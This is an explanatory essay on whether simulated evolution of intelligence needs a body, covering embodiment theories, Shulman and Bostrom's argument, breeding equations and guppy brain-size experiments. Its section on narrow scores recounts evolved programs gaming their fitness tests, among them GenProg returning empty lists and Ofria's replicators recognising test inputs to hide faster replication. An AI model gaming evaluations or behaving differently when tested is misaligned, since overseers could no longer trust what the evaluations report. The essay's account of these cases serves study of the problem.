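# Whether intelligence evolved in simulation needs a body

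## Evolving intelligence in simulation and what counts as a body

In digital evolution, a computer program keeps a population of simulated agents, copies some imperfectly, deletes others, and repeats this over many generations. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s worked out on paper how a machine could copy itself and pass on its mutations. Biologists now use such programs to study evolution under controlled conditions, and engineers use them to evolve solutions to design problems.

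In nature, a brain evolves inside an animal that also has to grow, feed itself, breed, escape predators and eventually die. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make the animal more intelligent. A programmer simulating evolution can drop most of these conditions and select for intelligence alone. Her agents might never age or be attacked, and the program could create their offspring for them. What would evolve, and would it still need a body? Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that selecting for intelligence directly should be much faster than natural selection. But many cognitive scientists think the body is part of what makes an animal intelligent, in which case the programmer may be removing something she needs.

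### The evolutionary loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that evolution can happen in any medium where replication, variation and selection occur together. One of its examples, which is easy to work through with numbers, is a legged robot that has to learn a stable walk.

Suppose the robot's controller is a list of numbers that set when and how hard each leg pushes. The program starts with a population of 100 random controllers. It evaluates each one by running it in a simulated robot and recording how far the robot walks before it falls. It selects the ten controllers that went farthest, copies each of them ten times, and changes a few numbers at random in every copy. The 100 new controllers replace the old ones, and the loop starts again. Most changes make the robot fall sooner, but a few make it walk slightly farther. The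 program copies controllers with those changes more often, so the typical distance slowly increases even though nobody has worked out how the robot should walk. When the numbers are the connection weights of an artificial neural network, researchers call the method neuroevolution.

The program reproduces a robot by copying a list of numbers, which requires nothing from the robot. This does not resemble biological reproduction, since the robot does not court a mate or carry or feed young.

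Some experiments run a learning loop inside the evolutionary one. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved the morphology of simulated walkers, meaning the shape and physical make-up of their bodies, and left control to lifetime learning. Each run began with 576 different bodies. An untrained neural network learned to move each body by trial and error over 5 million interactions with the environment, and the reward it was earning at the end of training became the agent's fitness. The program then drew agents in groups of four, picked the best of each group as a parent, and added one mutated copy of that parent's body to the population. Each child had to learn to control its body from scratch.

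### Explicit and implicit fitness

In both examples the experimenter decides what counts as success. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder chooses which animals to mate in the hope of getting faster or smaller ones. The digital form of this artificial selection is explicit fitness, where the experimenter defines a score and the program uses it to choose which agents to copy.

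With implicit fitness, agents are not scored. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) filled a grid world with foragers, more than 60,000 in the largest populations, each with its own small neural network, and gave them no reward or goal. A forager that gathers enough energy, water and "biomass" can take a reproduce action, which creates a child with a slightly altered copy of its network. Selection occurs only because foragers that find food leave more copies. Scarce water on dry land is a selection pressure in this world (a feature that makes one heritable trait leave more copies than another), even though no rule rewards agents for finding water.

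Some systems combine self-replication with goals set by the experimenter. In Avida, which dates from 1993, small computer programs copy themselves, and they copy faster if they solve chosen computing problems. Taylor points out that one well-known Avida study of how complex features evolve rewarded programs for solving nine problems of increasing difficulty, so the push towards complexity came from the designers.

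Researchers have long argued about whether artificial or natural selection can go further. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, an earlier world of self-copying programs, because he believed that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". He reasoned that creatures free to exploit one another will find ways of succeeding that no designer would have thought to reward. Tierra did produce surprises, but each run eventually settled into a state where only neutral variations appeared, and Taylor finds much the same stall across the field. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) removed the fitness function completely. Her agents kept evolving but then hit a hard limit on how complex they could become, so removing the fitness function is evidently not enough. A new kind of genome, which encodes a structure indirectly through a small pattern-generating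 network, finally produced signs of growing complexity.

Implicit fitness has a more basic drawback for someone who wants intelligence, because it selects for leaving copies. Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Implicit fitness also limits how much of the work of reproduction the programmer can take over. An experimenter who uses an explicit score can take over all of it. Under implicit fitness, agents succeed by reproducing, so the programmer can make reproduction easier but must leave some of the work to them.

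Explicit fitness requires a score for intelligence, but Hahm (2022) observes in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* that there is no widely agreed score, either among humans or across species.

### What "intelligence" means here

Legg and Hutter's definition is a reasonable working standard: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, spells out that coping with one fixed and known environment does not qualify. The agent has to learn and adapt in situations that nobody could wholly anticipate. In mathematical form, the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

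Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward is bounded. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent has to do well in a great many of them to score highly. The formula contains no body. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and sends back actions, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would cover disembodied systems as well as dogs and flies.

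No one can use this formula directly as a fitness score, because no procedure can compute K in general, so experimenters use narrower stand-ins. Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each of their three environments, gave them untrained controllers, and measured how well they learned eight new tasks, including climbing an incline and manipulating a ball. This tests performance on new problems, but the problems are all physical, and the test compares how much each body helps learning. Bejjani and colleagues look for particular behaviours, such as long trips inland for food. In *JaxLife*, a simulated world whose agents can program robots, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) track, among other things, how much energy each agent consumes, borrowing the idea that a civilisation's energy use reflects its technology. An agent could do well on any of these and still score poorly on Legg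 and Hutter's measure, so the meaning of a reported rise or fall in intelligence depends on which stand-in was used.

### Grades of embodiment

Researchers also disagree about what a body is. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, Ziemke (2003) distinguished six notions of embodiment used in the field. The loosest does not require a body in the ordinary sense: a system is embodied in an environment if each can disturb the state of the other. Stan Franklin, whom Ziemke cites, had a similar idea in mind when he argued that software without a physical body can be intelligent if it is an autonomous agent coupled to its surroundings. But the loosest notion is so broad that even a granite outcrop in the Antarctic counts as embodied, since the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind.

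Hahm requires sensors and actuators, which rules out the rock and gives a usable bottom grade, an input-output loop with an environment. A chess program belongs in this grade because it reads a position and its move changes the position it will read next, but it has no size or weight and nothing can injure it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists chess and backgammon among the games for which evolution has produced competitive agents, so the evolutionary loop runs well without a body.

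Bejjani and colleagues' foragers have slightly more of a body. Each occupies a grid cell that no other agent can enter, faces in one of four directions, and has a stomach of limited capacity. In some runs it also sees a seven-by-seven patch around it. But it has no limbs, and it steps forward with a single command that cannot fail through clumsiness.

Gupta and colleagues' walkers have bodies in a much fuller sense. Each has a spherical head and jointed cylindrical limbs, each limb with a length and a density, and moves in a physics simulator where a badly placed leg makes it fall. Evolution can add, remove or reshape the limbs, and there are about 10^18 possible bodies with fewer than ten limbs. Ziemke's scheme has no separate category for such a creature. The creature has an organism-like form, but he reserves physical embodiment for things that exist physically, which excludes software.

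A robot exists physically, and its build can reduce how much its controller has to do. Ziemke's example is a small wheeled robot that models how crickets find a calling mate. Its builders set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, and that spacing alone reduced the processing needed to pick out the right sound frequencies.

The living organism is at the top. A fish such as a guppy continually rebuilds its own tissues, and it dies if it stops. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such self-producing systems autopoietic and held that cognition is what living systems do in dealing with their environment. Cars and robots are not autopoietic, because something else makes their parts. Ziemke notes that if all life is cognitive, the theory no longer explains what is special about the minds of humans or other higher animals.

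These grades do not fall into a strict order. Ziemke also describes historical embodiment, in which a system's competence reflects a past of adapting to its surroundings. An evolved program might meet that standard where a hand-designed robot would not. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, would change the order more drastically. They argue that embodiment depends on taking part in building and maintaining a body under the threat of destruction, not on having a body and moving it about. A flat battery poses no such threat to a phone, which works just as well when someone plugs it in the next day. They conclude that a program that cannot move through space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. The foragers come a little closer to this than the walkers do, because they starve if they do not eat. That is probably not enough to satisfy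 Beaulieu and Kriegman, because the designers fixed the foragers' senses and actions in advance.

### Three senses of "needs a body"

Even with a definition settled, the statement that intelligence needs a body can mean quite different things.

The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean that intelligence cannot arise without one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents. Its main support is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. This is limited evidence, because every agreed example is also made of cells and is a product of evolution on Earth. Ma and Narayanan (2026) make this objection in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They add that survival is just one difficult, long-running goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could replace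 it. In their view, an agent needs grounding, meaning that its symbols must connect to something outside themselves that responds consistently. The disagreement is partly about how to define embodiment. Ma and Narayanan define it as presence in the physical world, so they count a simulated walker as disembodied, while under Hahm's definition even their imagined internet-roaming agent would arguably have a body of sorts.

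A milder claim is that intelligence develops sooner with a body. Ma and Narayanan accept this claim and expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. Large language models, which are trained mostly on text, already cast doubt on that forecast. Beaulieu and Kriegman grant that a machine able to choose its own actions may learn cause and effect faster than one learning from a fixed dataset, but they consider this a gain in efficiency that a large enough dataset could match. Testing the claim requires comparing systems with and without bodies, using the same measure of intelligence and the same computing budget.

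The strongest reading is that intelligence needs a body to operate, even after it exists. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes this view and treats physical limits and metabolic cost as constitutive of intelligence. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, explain "constitutive" with a car. A motor is part of what makes something a car, whereas fuel only causes it to run, so a car with an empty tank is still a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, critics of embodied cognition say that its proponents keep mistaking causes of cognition for constituents of it. The critics have a point about artificial agents. Newen and Gallagher cite research on how gestures help people form and express thoughts, which is good evidence that human thinking uses the hands but cannot establish that all thinking requires them.

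If a body were constitutive of intelligence, intelligence could not arise without one. But intelligence might need a body only while it develops, as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only while it is being built. One capable system with no body would therefore refute the claim that intelligence needs a body to operate, but refuting the claim that it needs one to develop would also require showing that bodies played no part in producing that system.

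A further thesis, which the encyclopedia calls conceptualization, is that an organism's body shapes which concepts it can acquire, so creatures with different bodies would understand the world differently. This may well be true, but it concerns what kind of intelligence evolves, not whether any does. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) is about right in holding that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body, but that the general notion of intelligence should not require a particular body, or any body at all.

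### A body and its costs

The programmer in the opening example removed ageing, reproduction and defence but kept her agents' bodies. These are bodily burdens, meaning time, energy or risk that an organism bears because it has a body. An animal has both a body and these burdens, but a simulated creature can have limbs, joints and weight without ever ageing.

| Agent | Body | Ageing | Reproduction | Food | Defence |
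|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved chess program | None; reads a board and picks moves | None | The program copies it | None | None; it can lose a game but not its life |
| Forager of Bejjani and colleagues | A position, a heading, health and a stomach | Damage that grows with age | Must gather spare biomass for each child | Energy, water and biomass | Needed in runs that allow attacks |
| Walker of Gupta and colleagues | Jointed limbs with mass, in simulated physics | No wear; newer agents displace it | The program copies it | None | None |
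| Guppy | Living tissue that it must maintain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The foragers have almost no body but face nearly every biological demand, whereas the walkers face very few despite their elaborate bodies. JaxLife resembles the forager world in this respect. Lu and colleagues argue that low-level control and evolving body shapes may be unnecessary for advanced reasoning, and they reduce each agent to a point on a map. Yet their agents burn energy with every action, need more of it as they age, and must store a minimum amount before they can reproduce.

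Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021), a plain-language account of the experiment, describes the walkers as "aging out". Gupta and colleagues count only the 576 most recent walkers as alive, so every walker eventually leaves the population. But its body never weakens, and nothing it does can postpone its removal.

Each walker also has a fixed amount of practice in which to learn to move, and a body that is hard to control uses up more of it. This burden comes with having limbs at all. The programmer can switch off old age, but she can remove this burden only by giving the agent a controller that already works.

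The foragers and the walkers differ in both their bodies and the selection pressures they face, so comparing them cannot show which difference affected what evolved. An experimenter has to keep the body the same and change one pressure at a time. Bejjani and colleagues do this by running foragers with the same senses in two versions of their world, one where agents can attack each other and one where they cannot.

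## Why selecting for intelligence alone should be faster

Experiments of this kind bear on a theoretical argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). The paper argues that natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence, and that an engineer running evolution on a computer could avoid much of the waste.

### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

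The expectation is one step in a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much evolutionary search as natural selection carried out in our past.
4. So people will before long be able to evolve human-level intelligence on computers.

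Shulman and Bostrom use "non-hard" for a world in which a smooth series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life eventually produce intelligence like ours. In the opposite case, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and perhaps one planet with life in 10^1000 produces such intelligence by luck.

Leaving out the demands of a body would reduce the computing power needed to evolve intelligence. An engineer who had to repeat everything evolution did would need an absurd amount, but only a small part of evolution's work on Earth was selection for intelligence. For example, cells had to evolve the chemistry that supplies them with energy, and this may have taken up a large share of all the selection that has ever happened. The engineer can skip that work because a computer runs on electricity.

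Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons why natural selection was also inefficient at producing intelligence in animals that already had brains. Better information processing often requires more energy or slows maturation, and selection removes the improvement when these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. A deadly environment makes this worse, because an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from what it learns. Each improvement then spreads slowly, which delays later improvements that build on it. Immune systems and parasites keep evolving against each other, which diverts selection from intelligence, though parasites may help an evolutionary search in other ways. Populations get stuck at local optima, where every small change makes a design worse even though a much better one exists further away. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal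 and doesn't exploit similarities between the effects of different mutations.

In the Nautilus article *The Virtue of Being Simple*, the neurobiologist Georg Striedter calls high intelligence "just one evolutionary strategy". The article reports that many creatures have become less intelligent over evolutionary time and benefited from it.

Only part of the saving that Shulman and Bostrom expect comes from freeing agents of the burdens of a body. Of the items on their list, energy use, slow growth, danger and disease are burdens of this kind. Local optima and wasted mutations would hamper an evolving chess program just as much, and an engineer can reduce them only by searching more cleverly. Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the total saving, and they doubted that it would be large enough to let real computers repeat evolution.

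Another objection is that our existence cannot by itself show that intelligence was easy to evolve. However rare intelligence is in the universe, any beings who ask about it will find that evolution produced their ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. They argue that its force depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. One rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, so it strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under the main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of some type. Our existence is then uninformative, but other evidence still counts. For example, octopuses, crows and elephants evolved learning, memory and tool use on separate branches from ours, so those abilities were probably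 not the hard part. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection weakens the argument but does not defeat it. The objection has even less force against the claim that direct selection is faster than natural selection, because dropping irrelevant burdens could speed up the search whether or not our ancestors were lucky.

### Intelligence tests as the fitness function

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an engineer could avoid local optima by giving agents intelligence tests that gradually get harder. They credit Legg (2008), who co-developed the universal intelligence measure, with the idea of using such tests to determine fitness, citing his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*.

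Legg argues that progress should be "far more rapid" if the fitness score is a general enough measure of intelligence, because natural selection favors intelligence only in the ecological niches where it helps to spread genes.

Simple environments carry the most weight in the universal measure, so Legg would begin the test with extremely trivial problems of pattern recognition and interaction. As agents learn to solve these, the experimenter adds harder problems but keeps the old ones, so that an agent cannot gain a new skill at the expense of its general competence. The easy problems also give the program a basis for choosing which early agents to copy, since nearly all of them would score zero on a test of only hard problems. Legg stresses that a reliable, smooth score can make even a complicated search fairly easy, whereas a deceptive one can make a seemingly simple problem practically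 unsolvable.

He would still give the agent a body. He notes that about 3 billion of the roughly 4 billion years since cellular life began passed before multicellular organisms appeared. The programmer can skip all of that by building a virtual body herself and leaving evolution to work only on the agent's intelligence. He would start with a simple body in a simple environment and scale up both. Shulman and Bostrom would depart further from nature. They think the best setting for evolving intelligence is probably quite unlike our ancestors' world, and that it should reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving more than fast instinctive reactions or a highly tuned visual system.

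Legg's "far more rapid" is a prediction that he did not test by experiment, and he says that nobody knows how well the universal measure would work as a fitness score. But plant and animal breeders have selected for chosen traits for much longer than programmers have, and their theory gives some idea of what speed to expect.

### How much faster?

The basic result is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

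The selection differential S is the chosen parents' average for a trait minus the average of the population they came from. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. The response R is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

Suppose that agents' scores on an intelligence test follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the program breeds from the top tenth. The parents will average about 117.5, so S is 17.5. If the heritability (h²) is 0.4, the offspring will average 107, because R = 0.4 × 17.5 = 7. The parents' other 10.5 points came from luck or from gene combinations that breeding breaks up. A programmer can increase R by breeding from a smaller fraction of the population, which raises S, or by testing each agent several times, which raises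 h² by reducing the effect of luck.

S depends on the units of the trait, so Walsh (2016) recommends dividing it by the trait's standard deviation, σ, when comparing traits. This gives the selection intensity, i = S/σ, and the equation becomes R = h²iσ. Breeding from the top tenth of a population gives an i of about 1.75 for any trait that follows a bell curve.

Now suppose that the program ranks agents on the sum of n different traits, of which intelligence is just one. The traits vary independently and have the same standard deviation and heritability. Each has variance σ², so the sum has variance nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. Choosing the top tenth therefore raises the parents' average sum by iσ√n. Each trait contributes an equal share of that rise, iσ√n divided by n, which is iσ/√n. The response in each trait is then

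R = h²iσ/√n

With nine traits, each improves one third as fast as it would if the program selected on it alone. In the example, the test score would rise by about 2.3 points per generation instead of 7.

*A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) gives the same relation from a farmer's point of view. Building on Hazel and Lush (1942), Young shows that selecting for n traits together produces √n times the total gain of selecting for one, or 1.41 times for two traits and 1.73 for three. A farmer who wants healthy, fertile and productive animals therefore does better by selecting for all three traits together, and the slower progress in each trait is a loss only to someone who wants a single one.

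Spreading selection over 100 equally important traits slows each of them only tenfold, and a thousandfold slowdown would take a million traits. But natural selection may weight traits unequally. If one other trait counts three times as much as intelligence, Young's formulas imply that intelligence improves at about 32 per cent (1/√10) of the speed it would reach if it were selected alone. If the other trait counts 100 times as much, the figure is 1 per cent. The saving from selecting for intelligence alone could therefore be very large if natural selection gave intelligence very little weight, but Shulman and Bostrom do not estimate that weight.

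In nature, strength in one trait often cannot make up for weakness in another. An animal that cannot fight off an infection dies however clever it is. This is closer to what Young calls independent culling, where a breeder sets a separate minimum for each trait and keeps only animals that meet them all. To keep one animal in ten with two equally important traits, the breeder has to let about 32 per cent pass on each. Each trait then improves about 64 per cent as fast as it would if the breeder selected for it alone, compared with 71 per cent when the breeder ranks animals on the sum of the two traits.

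An engineer cannot turn all of the selection freed from other traits into speed, because under the breeder's equation a population must still vary to respond to selection. Legg warns that under too much selection pressure, a population collapses around its fittest member and its relatives, and evolution gets stuck. Weaker selection preserves more diversity but raises scores more slowly. He describes one remedy, which tries to keep agents at many levels of fitness, including low ones. It had worked on several deceptive optimisation problems, but nobody had yet applied it to evolving neural networks or programs.

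### When selection on the body holds ability back

The √n rule assumes that traits vary independently, but many do not. *Multiple Traits*, a set of notes on livestock breeding, gives the example of dairy cattle, in which raising milk yield lowers fertility and vice versa. It warns that a breeder who alternates between the two can go round in a loop without making much progress.

An equation associated with the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande handles such links. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* writes it as

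R = Gβ

R is now a list of responses, one for each trait. β is a list of selection gradients, each of which measures how much fitness changes when one trait increases and the others stay the same. G is a table, or matrix, that has each trait's genetic variance on its diagonal and the genetic covariances between traits everywhere else. A positive covariance means that genes which raise one trait tend to raise the other, and a negative covariance means that they tend to lower it. For two traits the equation becomes

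R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

R₂ = G₂₂β₂ + G₁₂β₁

so a trait can change because of selection on something else. LibreTexts illustrates this with 634 medium ground finches, a species of Darwin's finch, of which only 15 per cent survived from 1976 to 1977. Among birds of the same weight and bill depth, those with shorter bills did slightly better, if anything. But selection strongly favoured heavy birds with deep bills, and the genes for weight and bill depth overlap heavily with the genes for bill length. The next generation had longer bills, averaging 10.95 millimetres compared with 10.63 before.

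Something similar could happen to intelligence. Take a simulated population with two traits, ability and bodily maintenance, each with a genetic variance of 1. The genetic covariance between them is −0.5, so genes that improve one tend to damage the other. This is a trade-off. Selection favours both traits, with a gradient of 0.2 on ability and 0.4 on maintenance. The change in ability per generation is

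(1 × 0.2) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0

Agents with higher ability leave more copies, but average ability stays the same because selection for maintenance lowers it exactly as fast as direct selection raises it. Maintenance improves by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

If the programmer stops selecting on maintenance, ability rises by 0.2 per generation and maintenance falls by 0.1. This fall does no harm in a world where nothing wears out, but the same agents would do worse if she switched wear back on.

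The result depends entirely on the covariance. The table gives the changes per generation for three values of it, with everything else the same.

| Genetic covariance | Ability, both traits selected | Ability, selection on maintenance dropped | Maintenance, both traits selected | Maintenance, selection on it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (trade-off) | 0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0 (no link) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0 |
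| +0.5 (shared benefit) | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Dropping selection on maintenance doesn't change how fast ability improves if the two traits have no covariance, but it halves that rate if the covariance is positive, because the programmer has removed a pressure that was helping. Positive links like this may matter for real brains. *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?* (Grabowski 2016) describes experiments on model organisms in which selection on either brain size or body size also changed the other, because the two traits share some genes. Brain size is only a rough proxy for intelligence, but these results are a reason not to assume that selection on the body always slows the evolution of intelligence.

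The middle row seems to contradict the √n rule, under which dropping irrelevant traits always helps, because the two hold different things fixed. The table holds the gradient on ability at 0.2, as if the programmer had removed one cause of death and changed nothing else. The √n rule holds the fraction of survivors fixed, so dropping a trait lets the program select harder on those that remain. If the programmer in the middle row did that, and the two traits had equal variance and no correlation of any kind, the gradient on ability would rise from 0.2 to √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45, more than doubling the rate of improvement even without a trade-off. An agent that stops ageing gives her no such gain unless she also tightens the selection on ability.

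Breaking a trade-off gives an extra gain only if the simulation contains one. An animal's brain draws on the same food as the rest of its body, and biologists have measured some of the resulting trade-offs. A simulated agent needs no extra energy for a larger neural network unless the programmer has written a rule that requires it. Adding such a rule and then removing it would produce a large speed-up, but this would mostly reflect the programmer's own rule.

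Links between traits can also arise from the way genomes store information, without any burden on the body. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in Aevol, a digital evolution system in which organisms could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours. The researchers first let secretion evolve with a small fitness penalty and then increased the penalty. Most populations soon lost the secretion genes, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the run. In those populations, the secretion genes frequently overlapped with essential metabolic genes, so mutations could hardly remove the former without damaging the latter. No one had designed this link, and the researchers found it only by examining the genomes. A programmer evolving intelligence could likewise have a trade-off in her population without knowing it.

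Lande's equation is also a short-term guide. LibreTexts compares a population to a climber who always walks up the nearest hill and stops at the top, even if a higher one is nearby. Correlations between traits bend the climber's path and can lead to a different hill, so removing a pressure can change where evolution ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Temporary losses of fitness can also help a population evolve a complex ability. In the Avida study of how complex features evolve, the hardest task was to decide whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half of the populations managed it, and in several of them the line of descent included harmful mutations. Two of those mutations cut fitness by half but set up a later mutation that completed the task. An engineer who copied only the highest scorers in every generation might have discarded those ancestors.

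### Narrow scores and narrow tricks

The equations describe how fast a population's score will rise, but a rising score may not mean rising intelligence. Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of anecdotes from people who work with digital evolution, and they think the most common surprise is probably that people select for something other than what they intended. Evolution can often find a loophole in a score more easily than it can find the behaviour the score was supposed to measure.

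In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk or crawl. He scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that picked up speed by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before the scoring started.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly. The test checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

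The most relevant case for anyone selecting on intelligence is an experiment on learning by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. They presented simulated agents with edible and poisonous foods, and changed which was which in every generation so that each agent would have to learn the difference during its lifetime. Networks evolved that scored as excellent learners, but they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could get a perfect record by eating every second item without looking at any of them.

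Natural selection has no such gap between the score and the goal, because an animal that found an easy trick for leaving more descendants would be fitter. The engineer speeds up evolution by setting her own standard, but the simulated animals can then evolve to exploit any mistake in it.

Defenders of direct selection can reply that tests can be varied and graded, as Legg proposed. Variation works in simple cases. When Ellefsen and his colleagues presented the food and poison in random order, the trick stopped working. Grading helps because agents must keep solving old problems while they face new ones, and a trick that suits one type of problem will probably fail on others.

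Still, randomising a test can leave a loophole open. Charles Ofria, who works with self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication so that he could study another effect. He tested each new mutant in an isolated environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication speeds in the main population eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that speed up replication only some of the time, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. Ofria was removing programs that improved, whereas an intelligence test would select for improvement, so agents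 would not come under the same pressure to hide what they can do.

Researchers also have to notice a loophole before they can close it, and that may take more effort than the project is worth. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had not ruled out. After the physicists corrected the model, evolution found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

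Using many tests also brings back the dilution that direct selection was meant to avoid. If an engineer ranks agents on nine tests that have nothing in common, each score improves at one third of full speed, just as with nine unrelated bodily traits. The penalty shrinks if the tests draw on a shared ability. Suppose every pair of scores has a correlation of r, both in the scores themselves and in the genes behind them. By the same derivation as the √n rule, each score then improves at √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n) of full speed. For nine tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is √(5/9), or about 75 per cent. A trick that works on only one test raises just one of the nine scores, so the ranking favours it much less than an equally large improvement in the shared ability.

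## What a larger brain costs animals and simulated agents

Biologists can look for trade-offs between intelligence and the rest of the body by breeding animals for larger brains or faster learning and checking what else changes in their descendants. They have good reason to expect trade-offs, because brains use a lot of energy. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, a review of breeding experiments on fruit flies, Kawecki notes that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest, and up to 50 per cent in infants.

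### Guppies bred for brain size

In 2011 biologists in Sweden began breeding guppies for brain size (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*). Their stock descended from more than 500 wild fish caught in a river in Trinidad. They set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs, and from each population they bred one line for large brains and one for small brains.

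A guppy's brain can't be weighed while the fish is alive, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two clutches of young, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. Because bigger fish tend to have bigger brains, they scored each parent on how much heavier or lighter its brain was than expected for its length, then added the two parents' scores. They bred the large-brained line from the offspring of the top fifth of pairs and the small-brained line from the offspring of the bottom fifth.

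This is artificial selection with an explicit score, and it worked quickly. The lines differed in relative brain size by 9 per cent after two generations and by up to 14 per cent after three, while body size stayed the same. The researchers estimated the heritability of brain size at around 0.63, so by the breeder's equation the young would inherit nearly two thirds of their parents' advantage. Having three independent pairs of lines helps to rule out chance, because one large-brained line might happen to carry genes for a short life, but all three are unlikely to.

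Some drawbacks of a larger brain appeared within two generations. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that large-brained fish developed smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. In later work on the same lines, large-brained fish also grew more slowly when young.

Large-brained fish also died sooner. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept 60 fourth-generation fish in individual tanks, with no predators and slightly more food than they could finish, and recorded their lifespans. The large- and small-brained lines differed by about 12 per cent in relative brain size. Large-brained fish lived for an average of 1,044 days, 18 per cent less than the 1,274 days for small-brained fish, and the gap was similar in males and females. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 22 per cent, but that is how much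 longer the small-brained fish lived than the large-brained ones.

The researchers suspect that large-brained fish use energy on their brains that would otherwise go to maintaining their bodies. This is plausible but unproven. Large-brained guppies don't eat more than small-brained ones, and nobody had measured whether they burn energy faster. The researchers also didn't investigate what the fish died of.

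Large-brained fish also had weaker innate immunity, the body's general response to anything foreign. In *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016) paired large-brained fish with small-brained ones and swapped a scale between the two fish in each pair. For eight days they scored the swelling, cloudiness and loss of pigment cells around the transplanted scale. This mostly tests innate immunity, because acquired immunity to a particular intruder takes longer to develop. Small-brained fish rejected the scale more strongly. When the researchers repeated the swap three weeks later, after acquired immunity had developed, the two kinds of fish responded equally. Competition for energy could explain the weaker innate response, but so could the large-brained fish's smaller guts, since the gut may play a part in immune defence. The experiment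 didn't test whether large-brained fish fall ill more often.

Researchers found all of these costs in safe tanks, where a guppy has little use for extra intelligence. For the 2015 experiment, the team built six artificial streams with shallow areas where guppies could hide. They put 800 guppies in each stream, half of them large-brained, and about six weeks later added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies. After 13 weeks with the predator, 50.2 per cent of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6 per cent of the small-brained females. In the paper's analysis of survival times, the large-brained females had a 13.5 per cent advantage.

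Brain size did not detectably affect male survival; 38.3 per cent of large-brained males and 40.0 per cent of small-brained males survived. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained males are better at avoiding predators but are also more colourful and so easier to see. They did not systematically observe the hunting, so this is a guess.

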